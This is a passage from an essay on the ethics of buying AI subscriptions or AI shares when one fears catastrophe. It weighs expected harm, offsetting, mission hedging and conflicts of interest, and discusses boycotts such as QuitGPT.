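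The flattening also affects attempts to help. A campaigner who is 99% sure of disaster can't say that a subscription hardly matters because the odds are so bad, and then expect a donation to safety research to improve those odds much. On the logistic curve, *p* scales the good and the harm by the same factor. Someone who pays for AI only to do safety research can therefore ignore *p* and ask whether the research does more good than the fee does harm. Only other benefits, such as saved time or better holidays, gain weight as the outlook gets worse.

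The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction can also weaken the reason for caution, by making people more impatient. People who may die early still have reason to invest for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. So the greater the threat, the less people gain from long-term investments, including investments in avoiding extinction. This may help explain why frightened people do so little, and even why some of them pay for chatbots. But an explanation of people's incentives doesn't make it less wrong to endanger others.

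### Asking for a clear margin

The critic also suggested a stricter rule than simple weighing, under which a contribution is acceptable only if its benefits *clearly* outweigh its harms. The defender thought this was too strict for small or indirect contributions. Someone whose last clean shirt has an AI company's logo on it might wear it to the laundry room at midnight. There is a tiny chance that a neighbour will see it and think a little better of the company, but it would be absurd to demand that the benefits of wearing the shirt clearly outweigh that risk. The critic replied that wearing a shirt out of laziness is very different from actively promoting AI.

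The harm in the example is so small that even a clean shirt is worth many times more, so the example is less of a problem for the rule than it looks. Ordinary driving is a harder test. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At $10 million a life, that is about 12 cents of expected harm a mile, some of it to the driver. If "clearly" means ten times the harm, a 20-mile trip to buy ice cream has to be worth $24. Plenty of people take such trips for less, and few think they are doing anything wrong. If it means twice the harm, the trip has to be worth $4.80, which is much easier to accept.

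By the same measure, a year's subscription at a *p* of 12.5% and an *m* of 0.001 does about as much expected harm as driving 10,000 miles, a fairly normal year's driving. Anyone who accepts those figures and drives to work can hardly call the subscription monstrous, though they should still ask whether it is as valuable to them as driving.

The best argument for a margin is that buyers judge their own cases, and someone who enjoys a product will tend to choose a low *m*. If buyers typically underestimate the harm by a factor of three, requiring the benefit to be three times the estimated harm only corrects the mistake. But a margin of three, or even ten, changes the decision only when the benefit and the harm are already fairly close. It doesn't settle a disagreement about *m* when one side's figure is a thousand times the other's.

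A stricter version is the precautionary principle, roughly that people should not do something that might be disastrous until there is good evidence that it's safe. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies this to whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can). It argues that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, however carefully developers build it. Häggström likewise thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it. Developers can at least run tests and publish the results, although he thinks present tests fall far short. A customer, however, has no way to prove that spending twenty dollars is harmless. The principle is reasonable for a company or a government, but an individual who applied it to every purchase could hardly buy anything.

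### Risks that nobody agreed to

Any weighing of reasons against risks allows one person's gain to outweigh another person's danger. Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous model has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because nobody knows the odds, billions of lives are at stake, and the people at risk, unlike the passengers, have not been asked.

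One explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to risks they haven't agreed to. But a right against *every* such risk would forbid almost everything. Crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström still crosses streets, though he guesses that the chance of this is above 10⁻³⁰.

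Asking for permission doesn't solve the problem. Sven Ove Hansson, who has written on the ethics of risk, notes that informed consent includes a right to opt out. Letting everyone veto projects that affect them would stop large projects, including those that have made people richer and healthier, but without a veto some people would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI is a central issue. A customer can't arrange that, but one who thinks the vote would go against AI has a reason to be uneasy about paying for it in the meantime.

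The right could instead apply only to risks above a certain size. A subscription at a *p* of 12.5% and an *m* of 0.001 raises each person's chance of being killed by AI by about 1 in 67 trillion. A limit that permits driving could not reasonably forbid that. A developer whose next model adds a percentage point to that chance would be far over any sensible limit. On this view the developer violates people's rights, but the customer doesn't unless helping the developer is also a violation. The customer's main worry would then be complicity in what the developer does.

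Another possibility is to permit risks that come from a shared practice that benefits everyone. Pedestrians put up with cars partly because cars bring them food and ambulances. It is hard to say whether AI is such a practice. Someone who never uses it faces the same chance of extinction as its heaviest user, but might also benefit from the medicines it helps discover.

Rights and weighing respond differently as the danger grows. If an acceptable level of risk exists, crossing it turns a permissible gamble into a violation, but going from 15% to 30% doesn't turn one violation into two. A line like that also needs a clear statement of what it applies to. Häggström warns against reading Aaronson's 2% as a limit for each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

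0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. No single payment will ever create enough risk to reach a limit on acceptable risk, so the limit can restrain anyone only if it applies to the whole enterprise their money supports.

### Probabilities too small to count

Many people will feel that nobody should have to think about a chance of 1 in 67 trillion. Bradley Monton argues similarly in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. He warns that otherwise they will keep taking gambles that almost certainly leave them poor, because the prize is large enough to make up for the odds. Proposed cut-offs are often based on risks that people ignore in daily life. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* lists two, the Comte de Buffon's 1 in 10,000 (the chance that a 56-year-old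 would die on a given day) and the Marquis de Condorcet's 1 in 144,768.

People in many jobs take much smaller risks seriously. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped one briefing would add much less risk than that. Passengers still admire pilots who prepare for emergencies they will probably never face, and don't consider them gullible for doing so.

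The bigger problem with a cut-off is that it permits so much. At Condorcet's figure, a *p* of 12.5% and an *m* of 1, an investor could put $110 million into AI before reaching the cut-off. By the investor's own beliefs, that would cause an expected 55,000 deaths. About 18,000 such investors could supply the whole $2 trillion, with each treating their contribution to a one in eight chance of extinction as zero.

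*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) makes a similar point with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and people have many defences against it. Each defence is cheap and very unlikely to work, but if people launch enough, one almost certainly will. A person who ignores small probabilities won't launch any. Kosonen thinks it plausible that people in such cases should consider the chance that together they will make a difference.

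A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper asks why one person should care about that collective chance. Someone who judges acts by their results compares the options they actually have, and getting everybody else to launch isn't one of them. The commenter is right that collective chances fit badly with judging acts one at a time. But the expected-value case for launching doesn't depend on them. Each person should launch if the small chance of stopping the asteroid is worth the small sacrifice, and only the cut-off rules this out. A reply to *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* adds that the cut-off also gives the wrong answer for a single person who can repeat an act many times. If enough repetitions would turn a tiny chance into a near certainty, it would be a mistake to refuse each one because its own effect is tiny.

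Giving up cut-offs also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, meaning that even a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh any certainty. It can be timid, meaning that much larger stakes can fail to make up for slightly worse odds. Or it can reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

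An act with a 60% chance of killing two people seems worse than one that certainly kills one person, because it kills 1.2 people on average. Suppose each further step also doubles the deaths and multiplies the chance by 0.6. After 33 steps, the act has a 1 in 21 million chance of killing everyone alive. Someone who agrees that each step makes things worse must conclude that this is worse than certainly killing one person. Someone who uses Condorcet's cut-off rejects the 24th step, because they count a 1 in 127,000 chance of killing 8 million people in full but ignore a 1 in 211,000 chance of killing 17 million.

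The first conclusion is easier to accept. If only people now alive count, the harm can't exceed eight billion deaths, which limits how reckless a choice can be. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might one day live on Earth. If they count too, a one in a million chance of extinction comes to 10 billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only the living count. Häggström takes the 8,000 very seriously but doesn't claim that it settles the matter, since philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes. That disagreement is a good reason to count only the living when estimating the harm of buying a subscription.

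Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends rounding small probabilities to zero for a more practical reason: people's evidence is often too coarse to support them. The argument fits AI subscriptions well, since nobody has evidence that could distinguish 1 in 67 trillion from 1 in 67 quadrillion. But evidence that coarse can't rule out 1 in 67 billion either, and at that figure the same subscription does over a million dollars of harm a year. The number also comes from dividing up a large risk rather than observing a small one. If the buyer believes in the large risk, poor evidence about their own share is a reason to consider a wide range of values for *m* rather than set it to zero.

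### Not knowing which way the effect goes

The arguments so far assume that a contribution, if it has any effect, adds to the danger. Some worried customers doubt this. In a discussion headed *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a commenter points out that small chances of preventing an AI catastrophe come with small chances of causing one. Most people in AI safety think some of their field's respected projects make things worse, but they disagree about which.

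*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AGI raises the risk of catastrophe, because developers who want to be first give safety a lower priority. It describes several kinds of catastrophe that depend on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to dismiss the others. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, people could still misuse it, or smaller harms could build up. A subscriber who pays a company because its safety research looks promising may be helping to reduce only one of these dangers.

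A contribution might also help. The money may go to a developer that is more careful than its rivals. Heavy use of today's systems may reveal their faults while the damage is still small. If a serious failure is bound to happen eventually, and stronger systems do more damage when they fail, a slowdown that only postpones the first failure could make it worse.

Let *s* be the buyer's probability that their payment raises the danger, and suppose for simplicity that it would otherwise lower the danger by the same amount. The expected harm then has to be multiplied by

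2*s* − 1.

If the buyer is 100% confident that AI money does harm, the required benefit stays at $1,200. At 60% it drops to $240, and at 50% it disappears. Below 50%, the buyer thinks the subscription makes the world safer and needs no other reason to keep it. Serious doubt about whether AI money does harm or good can therefore greatly lower the required benefit, but a buyer who thinks harm is even slightly more likely still needs some benefit.

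In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell (2023) describes Hilary Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases of ignorance about an act's effects. In simple cases, an act may have huge effects in either direction, but there is no reason to expect one more than the other. Saving a stranger might lead to a genocide centuries later or prevent one, and people can reasonably treat those possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cases, there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Payments to AI companies look like a complex case, so it isn't justified to treat good and bad effects as equally likely and then ignore them.

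Some philosophers think that in complex cases people should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a subscriber gains $1,000 a year and thinks the effect on everyone else is between $3,000 of harm and $500 of benefit. The subscription's total value is then between −$2,000 and $1,500, and neither keeping it nor cancelling it is better across the whole range. If that makes both choices permissible, then almost any act with a large and disputed effect is permissible too. Chappell worries that this approach might even leave people with no more reason to support the Against Malaria Foundation than to support an imaginary charity *for* malaria.

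Chappell would keep the initial judgement until somebody offers a better one. Saving a child has a visible good effect, and vague worries about the distant future don't cancel it. A subscriber might try the same defence, since the time she saves is easy to see and the catastrophe isn't. But she already believes that the money going into AI makes a catastrophe more likely. By the critic's default, her own payment probably does too, until she finds a reason to think otherwise. Chappell also argues that "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean" is what matters, so the subscriber can't dismiss her effect as trivial beside everything else that will shape AI.

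The more a buyer spends, the harder they should work to find out whether their money adds to the danger or reduces it. Chappell thinks someone who directs billions in grants should probably investigate such questions, while a small donor can often leave them alone. Anthropic's large customers spend about $2.2 million a year each. At a *p* of 12.5% and an *m* of 0.001, that spending does $11 million of expected harm if it adds to the danger, or the same amount of expected good if it reduces the danger by as much. A company that spends this much and whose managers fear AI could pay someone to study the question for a year. An ordinary subscriber can reasonably go with their best guess.

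## Hedging, earning to give and offsetting

Saved time and better holidays are small benefits compared with the harm of a catastrophe, so worried customers and investors often point to other benefits. They say they will give their gains to safety research, or that they have to use AI to understand it. Such benefits could reach everyone, so in principle they could be as large as the harm.

### Shares that pay most when AI moves fast

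Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when one's cause most needs money. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) develops the idea for charitable foundations. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares. If smoking spreads, the shares go up and the foundation has more to spend on fighting it. The foundation loses money if smoking dies out, but it no longer needs that money.

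*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* extends the idea to AI and other causes. It gives an example of a $1 million fund facing two equally likely futures. The example is about climate change, but the same numbers can illustrate AI:

| | AI advances slowly | AI advances fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from an ordinary portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from AI shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
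| Healthy years of life gained per $1,000 donated | 10 | 100 | |
| Healthy years gained, ordinary portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Healthy years gained, AI shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The AI shares earn less on average because the fund gives up diversification, but they do more good because they pay out when money is most useful. Compared with the ordinary portfolio, they earn $10,000 more in the fast future and $40,000 less in the slow one. They therefore do more good only if a dollar is more than four times as useful in the fast future as in the slow one.

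Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when a problem is bigger. Each additional loss may do more damage than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy's effect may grow in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a certain fraction of smokers to quit.

It is less clear that safety research works like this. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might be the one that makes AI safe. If AI progresses quickly, researchers have time for fewer draws, and each draw matters more because someone else would be less likely to find the same idea later. But if AI progresses so quickly that researchers will almost certainly run out of time, one more draw is worth very little, and a donor should prefer to have the money in a future where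 AI progresses slowly.

The shares also have to track the thing the donor is worried about. Using data from 1973 to 2013, the same essay found a correlation of only 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, and 0.04 after removing market-wide movements. Between 2008 and 2021, the correlation with AI test scores was 0.17 for chip shares and 0.15 for the S&P 500. The essay concluded that hedging usually looked worse than ordinary investing. The link may be closer for a company that does little besides AI, but AI could advance quickly while competition keeps any one company's profits low.

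*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the worse possibility that AI shares will crash in the futures where safety work most needs money. It also gives the counterargument that a crash would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected. In that case the donor would lose money when it mattered less, which is how a hedge should work. But share prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous AI is. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July.

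The hedge may also be expensive, because other people want it too. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models households that buy AI shares in case AI takes their incomes. If the chance of a sudden leap in AI is 1% in each period, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares, relative to their dividends. (AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper, and Chen warns in the preface that a different result in it is wrong as stated.)

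### Money that arrives too late

In Chen's model, the extra value of AI shares shrinks as extinction becomes more likely, since nobody survives to collect the dividends. Critics of mission hedging similarly argue that money is useless if everyone is dead.

The reply is that the shares only have to pay off *before* the disaster. If AI companies become enormously valuable a few years before their systems become lethal, donors can sell their shares and spend the money while it can still change the outcome. Let *u* be the chance that, in the fast future, the money arrives in time. In the example, the advantage of AI shares in that future falls from 1,000 healthy years to 1,000 × *u*, while their disadvantage in the slow future stays at 400, so the hedge is worth having only if *u* is above 0.4.

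Someone who expects AI to go from useful to lethal within months, or whose shares are hard to sell, should put *u* well below that. Jaan Tallinn has admitted that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds works badly if AI arrives very soon.

Even if a donor's money arrives in time, plenty of other money may arrive with it. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimates that people who care about AI safety are worth tens of billions of dollars but spend only hundreds of millions a year on it. Much of that wealth is in AI companies, so if AI takes off, many donors will get rich at the same time and there will be more funding than good projects. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives the example of a donor who could supply half of a year's funding by giving $1 billion now. If the donor waits until everyone's AI shares have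 grown tenfold, their $10 billion might be only 1% of that year's funding.

That essay replies to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks large donors should mostly wait until AI is rapidly improving itself. According to the essay, he estimated that such a donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, whereas it recommends 30–50%. One argument for waiting is that donors will know more later. In an invented example from a commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, $1 for a project today does as much good as $1.70 in a year, so waiting is better only if investments return more than 70%. The chance of finding a better project in the meantime might lower that threshold to 40%, which is still a very high return.

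All this weakens the hedge, because the more AI shares other donors hold, the less likely a dollar is to do four times as much good in the fast future. Hedging still gives some donors a reason to own AI shares, provided they have a definite plan to spend the money in time. In *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019), Roth Tran calls hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and does not recommend it to universities, whose missions are broader. An ordinary saver who will keep the profits has no mission to hedge. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* warns against using the argument to fund start-ups, which might not find the money elsewhere.

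### Giving away the gains

A simpler plan is to make money from AI and give it to safety work. Only the returns above what other shares would have earned count in favour of this plan, because the investor could have bought those shares and given away their returns instead.

The investor with $40,000 in AI shares adds at most about $1,500 to the industry's cash. Suppose the shares earn $2,000 more than the alternatives would have, and the investor donates all of the extra return to safety work. The plan then does more good than harm if a dollar of safety work removes at least three-quarters as much danger as a dollar of AI development adds. If the investor donates only a tenth of the extra return, a dollar of safety work has to remove seven and a half times as much danger as a dollar of development adds. If AI shares do no better than other shares, there is nothing extra to donate, so an investor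 who thinks the market prices AI correctly has to rely on hedging instead.

The same test applies to someone who pays for a chatbot in order to earn more. If the chatbot costs $240 a year and brings in an extra $1,000, they could give half of the extra income, $500, to safety work. The donation would then offset the harm from the fee if each dollar spent on safety did about half as much good as a dollar spent on development does harm.

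People who do safety research have a stronger case. A researcher on $100,000 a year who saves one week's work with a chatbot gains about $1,900 of research time, roughly eight times the fee. Saving two weeks would satisfy even someone who insists on a tenfold margin, as long as safety research does about as much good per dollar as development does harm. This argument holds only if the researcher spends the saved time on research and the research makes AI safer.

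### Matching the subscription

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, found the model very useful but didn't want to contribute to an arms race. The user proposed matching the $20 monthly fee with a donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on AI risk, and thinking of the price as $40 a month with half going to safety. This is offsetting, which means paying to reduce a harm or risk by at least as much as one's own act adds to it.

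There is no reason why equal dollars should mean equal risk. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimated that technical safety research received about $100 million a year, and the whole field some multiple of that. Suppose the field has spent $2 billion in total, a thousandth of the $2 trillion spent on AI. If that $2 trillion created a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, the average safety dollar matches the average AI dollar as long as all safety work so far has lowered that chance by at least

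12.5 × (2 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0125 percentage points.

Someone who thinks that safety work has lowered the risk by one percentage point could offset a $20 fee with 25 cents. This kind of offsetting doesn't work for people who think safety work has achieved nothing or has helped companies build more powerful AI.

These ratios are averages, and the effect of one more gift can differ from the average, just as the effect of one more fee can. A subscriber who says that OpenAI would build the same models without her $20 should also ask whether MIRI would do the same research without her gift. One commenter on the same post says that MIRI isn't short of money, though they would still choose it over three other groups the post discusses. The gift also doesn't offset anything if she was going to give MIRI $240 this year anyway.

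She could avoid some of this guesswork by giving to a charity with better evidence. Suppose a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000. If every AI dollar does average harm, a year's subscription causes an expected 0.12 deaths, and saving that many lives costs $600. If *m* is 0.001, offsetting the subscription costs 60 cents. Simple weighing seemed to require a benefit of $1,200 in that case, but only because the calculation used a value of $10 million per life, far more than it costs to save one.

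### Cancelling a risk or making up for it

It is hard to believe that 60 cents settles the matter. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) similarly points out that if emitting and offsetting were morally the same as not emitting, the average American could go on producing more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt, at a cost of $210. The paper rejects this equivalence.

Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that someone can sometimes make an excessively risky act permissible by pairing it with another that reduces the risk by the same amount. They distinguish "sequestering", where people take as much carbon out of the air as they put in, from "forestalling", where they prevent emissions that would otherwise have happened. Berkey (2024) explains in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* that they think sequestering will often make emitting permissible, while forestalling typically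 won't.

A gift to safety research looks more like forestalling. It doesn't take the subscriber's money back from OpenAI, and if it works, it reduces a danger that other people are creating. The closest thing to sequestering might be using the chatbot so heavily that serving the subscriber costs OpenAI more than the fee.

Berkey is sceptical of the distinction between taking carbon out of the air and stopping someone else from putting it in, and proposes a different account. One reason for doubt is that people threatened by a flood care how likely it is, and have little reason to care which of the two the emitter did. Barry and Cullity could answer that it matters who is responsible, and that a man who fires a gun into the air over a crowd hasn't made this acceptable by talking another man out of doing the same.

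The philosopher Orri Stefánsson raises another objection, that emissions may harm one group while the offset helps another. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity reply with a lottery in which a ball drawn from a bag decides who will be harmed. Shaking the bag before the draw may well change who that is, but it doesn't worsen anyone's prospects. In their view, emitting and offsetting can be like shaking the bag. In *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, Byrne also defends offsetting, arguing that a person can make someone's death more likely without becoming more likely to be the killer.

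This objection is weaker for AI than for carbon, because extinction would kill everyone. If a gift lowers the chance of extinction by as much as a subscription raises it, nobody is in more danger than before. Timing could still matter. If the subscription raises the chance of a disaster in 2030 and the gift lowers the chance of one in 2060, an 80-year-old bears extra risk while only younger people benefit from the gift.

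The malaria gift has a bigger problem, because it protects only some of the people whom the subscription endangers. Thomas Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* discusses a similar case, in which a meat eater gives to a charity that helps animals other than the ones eaten. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey argues that the people put at risk don't always have first claim on the money. If they are already unjustly well off, people who could die of malaria may have a stronger claim. That could justify sending the money where it saves the most lives, but the donor would then be making amends for the risk without removing it.

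If doing enough good elsewhere can make up for any wrong, a rich person could offset a murder with donations. *Ethics Offsets* considers someone who kills a person and spends up to a million dollars saving someone just like the victim, or even ten such people. Its best answer, which by its own account isn't fully convincing, is that the killer crosses a line that less scrupulous people might then cross too. Anyone who thinks some wrongs can be offset but murder can't has to say where the limit lies, and any sharp limit will look arbitrary.

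The clearest difference is that the murderer has a victim, who gets nothing from the lives saved afterwards. A subscriber who offsets the added risk as she creates it may never have put anyone in more danger. But if her gift comes years later, or does a different kind of good, people have borne the risk and she can only compensate for it. Even a perfect offset doesn't answer the objection that she is complicit, if that objection holds, because a person who gives equal sums to an arms dealer and a peace campaign has still helped the arms dealer.

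Matching the fee with a gift to safety research is still better than paying the fee alone, and the gift could do more good than the fee does harm if the research works even moderately well. But that doesn't mean subscribing is the best choice, since the subscriber could cancel and still give the $20.

### A stake in the answer

A person who owns AI shares gains if governments decide that the danger is small. Someone with $500,000 in Anthropic shares would lose $250,000 if a pause in development halved the share price. It would be surprising if this never affected how they judged the case for a pause.

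On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant urged AI safety donors to sell their AI shares, comparing them to climate donors who invest in oil. The main worry was that owners would let themselves believe, for instance, that a pause was impossible or that they should wait for one more rise before selling and donating. Someone suggested moving the shares into a fund that can pay out only to charity, so that the owners wouldn't profit personally. The participant answered that donors also like the idea of giving away a billion dollars, so they would still want the shares to go up.

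They also disagreed about how far to go. The participant who wanted donors to sell thought index funds were acceptable, because holding them expresses no view on AI and nobody can separate themselves from society completely. An opponent replied that seven large technology companies made up around 30% of the S&P 500, so a neutral donor would need funds that exclude them and might even have to bet against AI. Another participant shared the worry about bias but thought selling could cost too much. If AI companies grew from 5% of the market to over half of it, donors who had sold would miss most of the gains when the money might be most useful.

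Nobody in that discussion had measured the bias, so they were comparing a guess about psychology with a guess about the stock market. The bias probably depends on how much of a person's wealth is at stake, and its consequences depend on how many people rely on their judgement. A teacher with an ordinary pension fund therefore has little reason to sell on these grounds, while a policy adviser with most of their savings in one AI company has a strong reason to sell, or at least to disclose the investment. Betting against AI isn't a good alternative, because it gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate the danger.

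The problem can also affect people who own no shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that AI companies have made some of their safety-minded employees rich, and that those employees now fund the organisations that evaluate the companies. ("Moloch" is a nickname for a bad outcome that nobody chose.) An evaluator who owns no AI shares might still depend on a donor whose wealth would shrink if the evaluator's report were too damning.

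### Using it to understand it

Critics of AI often say they have to use it to know what they are talking about. This is a good reason for some use, since a person who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will have badly outdated ideas about what AI can do and may worry about the wrong things.

But the reason gets weaker with each month of use. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 12.5% and *m* at 0.001, a month's subscription needs to bring about $100 of benefit. A journalist might easily learn something worth that much in the first month, but would probably learn far less in the sixth. One LessWrong user who planned to pay for ChatGPT for a single month advised others to set a deadline too. Subscribing for two months a year, after major releases, costs $40 instead of $240. People can learn much of the rest from free versions, published tests and models they run on their own computers.

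Someone who wants to understand the danger of AI can learn a lot by spending a few weekends trying to make a model fail. Using it every day to write email teaches them little more about the danger, so they need another reason to keep paying for it. Researchers who test AI for dangerous behaviour, however, have to keep using the newest models, including expensive ones, and an official who regulates workplace AI should know how it performs on real tasks over time.

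## Boycotts, public promotion and charges of hypocrisy

Someone who quietly cancels a $20 subscription keeps $240 a year from an AI company. If she tells her friends why, some of them may cancel too and persuade others in turn. Suppose each person who cancels persuades an average of 0.3 more people. The first cancellation then leads to

1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4

cancellations, counting her own. If each person persuades 0.9 others, it leads to ten. Praise for a product can spread in the same way. A public cancellation also tells the company why it lost a customer, and it may suggest to politicians that voters would support regulation. But people who hear about it can also see what else she buys, so acting in public exposes her to the charge of hypocrisy.

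### Helping without making a difference

A boycott may succeed even though it would have gone just as well without any particular member, which makes it hard to say why that member should join. Nefsky's answer is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the conditions. If an act could be part of what causes an outcome, it could help as long as, when the person acts,

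- the outcome might happen,
- it might fail to happen, and
- it might fail at least partly because too few people acted in this way.

The third condition rules out wasted effort. A driver who knows that parking is free after six might find her meter already paid until six and add more coins anyway. If an officer then sees a time later than six on the meter and doesn't write a ticket, her coins are part of the reason, but they didn't help, because she could no longer have got a ticket for putting in too few. Giving a pint of water to the thirsty men in Parfit's desert meets the conditions, since they might go on suffering because too few people gave water. So does cancelling a subscription during a boycott that might succeed but might also fail because too few people join.

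Nefsky thinks that solidarity can't replace this kind of reason. Kutz holds that people should add their water because they would be intentionally doing their part in a shared project. But someone who suspects that their pint is useless will also doubt that adding it counts as doing their part. If doing one's part only means expressing concern, they could hold up a supportive banner and keep the water. Similarly, a subscriber could share a boycott post and go on paying.

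The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren suggest that people take part just by adding to the relevant quantity, whatever they intend. In their version, someone has a reason to add water even if they know nobody else will. Nefsky objects that she would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if everyone in the city walked down it at once. The view can avoid this objection by counting only groups that might really form, but Nefsky thinks that adding to the quantity seems important only because people assume it is useful.

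Fanciullo objects to Nefsky's account with a case involving no other donors. A single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and it is as likely to release them as enough donors were to give. Adding your pint seems pointless, since the machine alone determines whether the men get relief. Yet the men might still suffer for lack of water, so Nefsky's conditions seem to give you a reason to add it. She could reply that the shortage has to be a shortage of *acts*, and that machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines that may each release one pint, just as each of the original donors might. It is hard to believe that you have a good reason to help alongside 9,999 people but none alongside 9,999 machines with the same odds.

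Expected effects explain both reactions better than the difference between people and machines does. With one machine, the cart will hold almost nothing or almost everything, and a pint is very unlikely to matter in either case. With 9,999 separate contributors, the total could be almost anything, including a level at which one more pint affects how somebody feels. Nefsky denies that a single drop can ever do that, so she would not accept this explanation. But the one-machine case is a problem for boycotts. If an AI company will slow down only when its largest investor withdraws, and that investor ignores subscribers, cancelling a subscription is like adding a pint when a machine controls the rest of the water.

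Nefsky's conditions are also either met or not met. They might show that a subscriber has some reason to join a boycott, but not whether that reason outweighs the product's usefulness.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, one of the most visible boycotts of an AI company, began over politics. A loose coalition of activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting everyone at risk from AI weapons and mass surveillance for the sake of profit.

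The organisers reported rapidly rising participation, but they didn't always count the same thing. At first they reported 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled or said they would. The next figure, 700,000, was also for pledges, and nobody had independently verified it, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. By early March the total was 2.5 million, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this included people who had only shared the boycott on social media. In June the campaign claimed four million on its website, based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

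The number of paying customers who left is even less certain. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* cites the website's claim that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by the whistleblower charity Psst.org, the organisers said they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, and that this had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no public share price at the time, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The $1.5 billion is about 31 times what 200,000 subscribers pay in a year, so the organisers may have multiplied lost revenue by a typical ratio of company value to revenue.

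At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $12 million a quarter, or 0.2% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and 1.5 million would cost it 1.6%. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines ten million users leaving, one in twenty of them paying subscribers. That would cost OpenAI $10 million a month, which over twelve months is about 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for that year.

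App data show a sharp reaction to the Pentagon deal but a small loss of users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that American uninstalls rose 295% in a day. The organisers have put the rise at almost 600%. One-star reviews rose 775%, but the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2% lower than the week before. Visits to the website fell 17%. These figures cover only a single weekend.

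Later data can't isolate the boycott's effect. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. If subscribers elsewhere left at a similar rate, around ten million of ChatGPT's 50 million would have left in that time, for all sorts of reasons. A couple of hundred thousand boycotters would be hard to detect among them, and some of the people who pledged to cancel might have left anyway.

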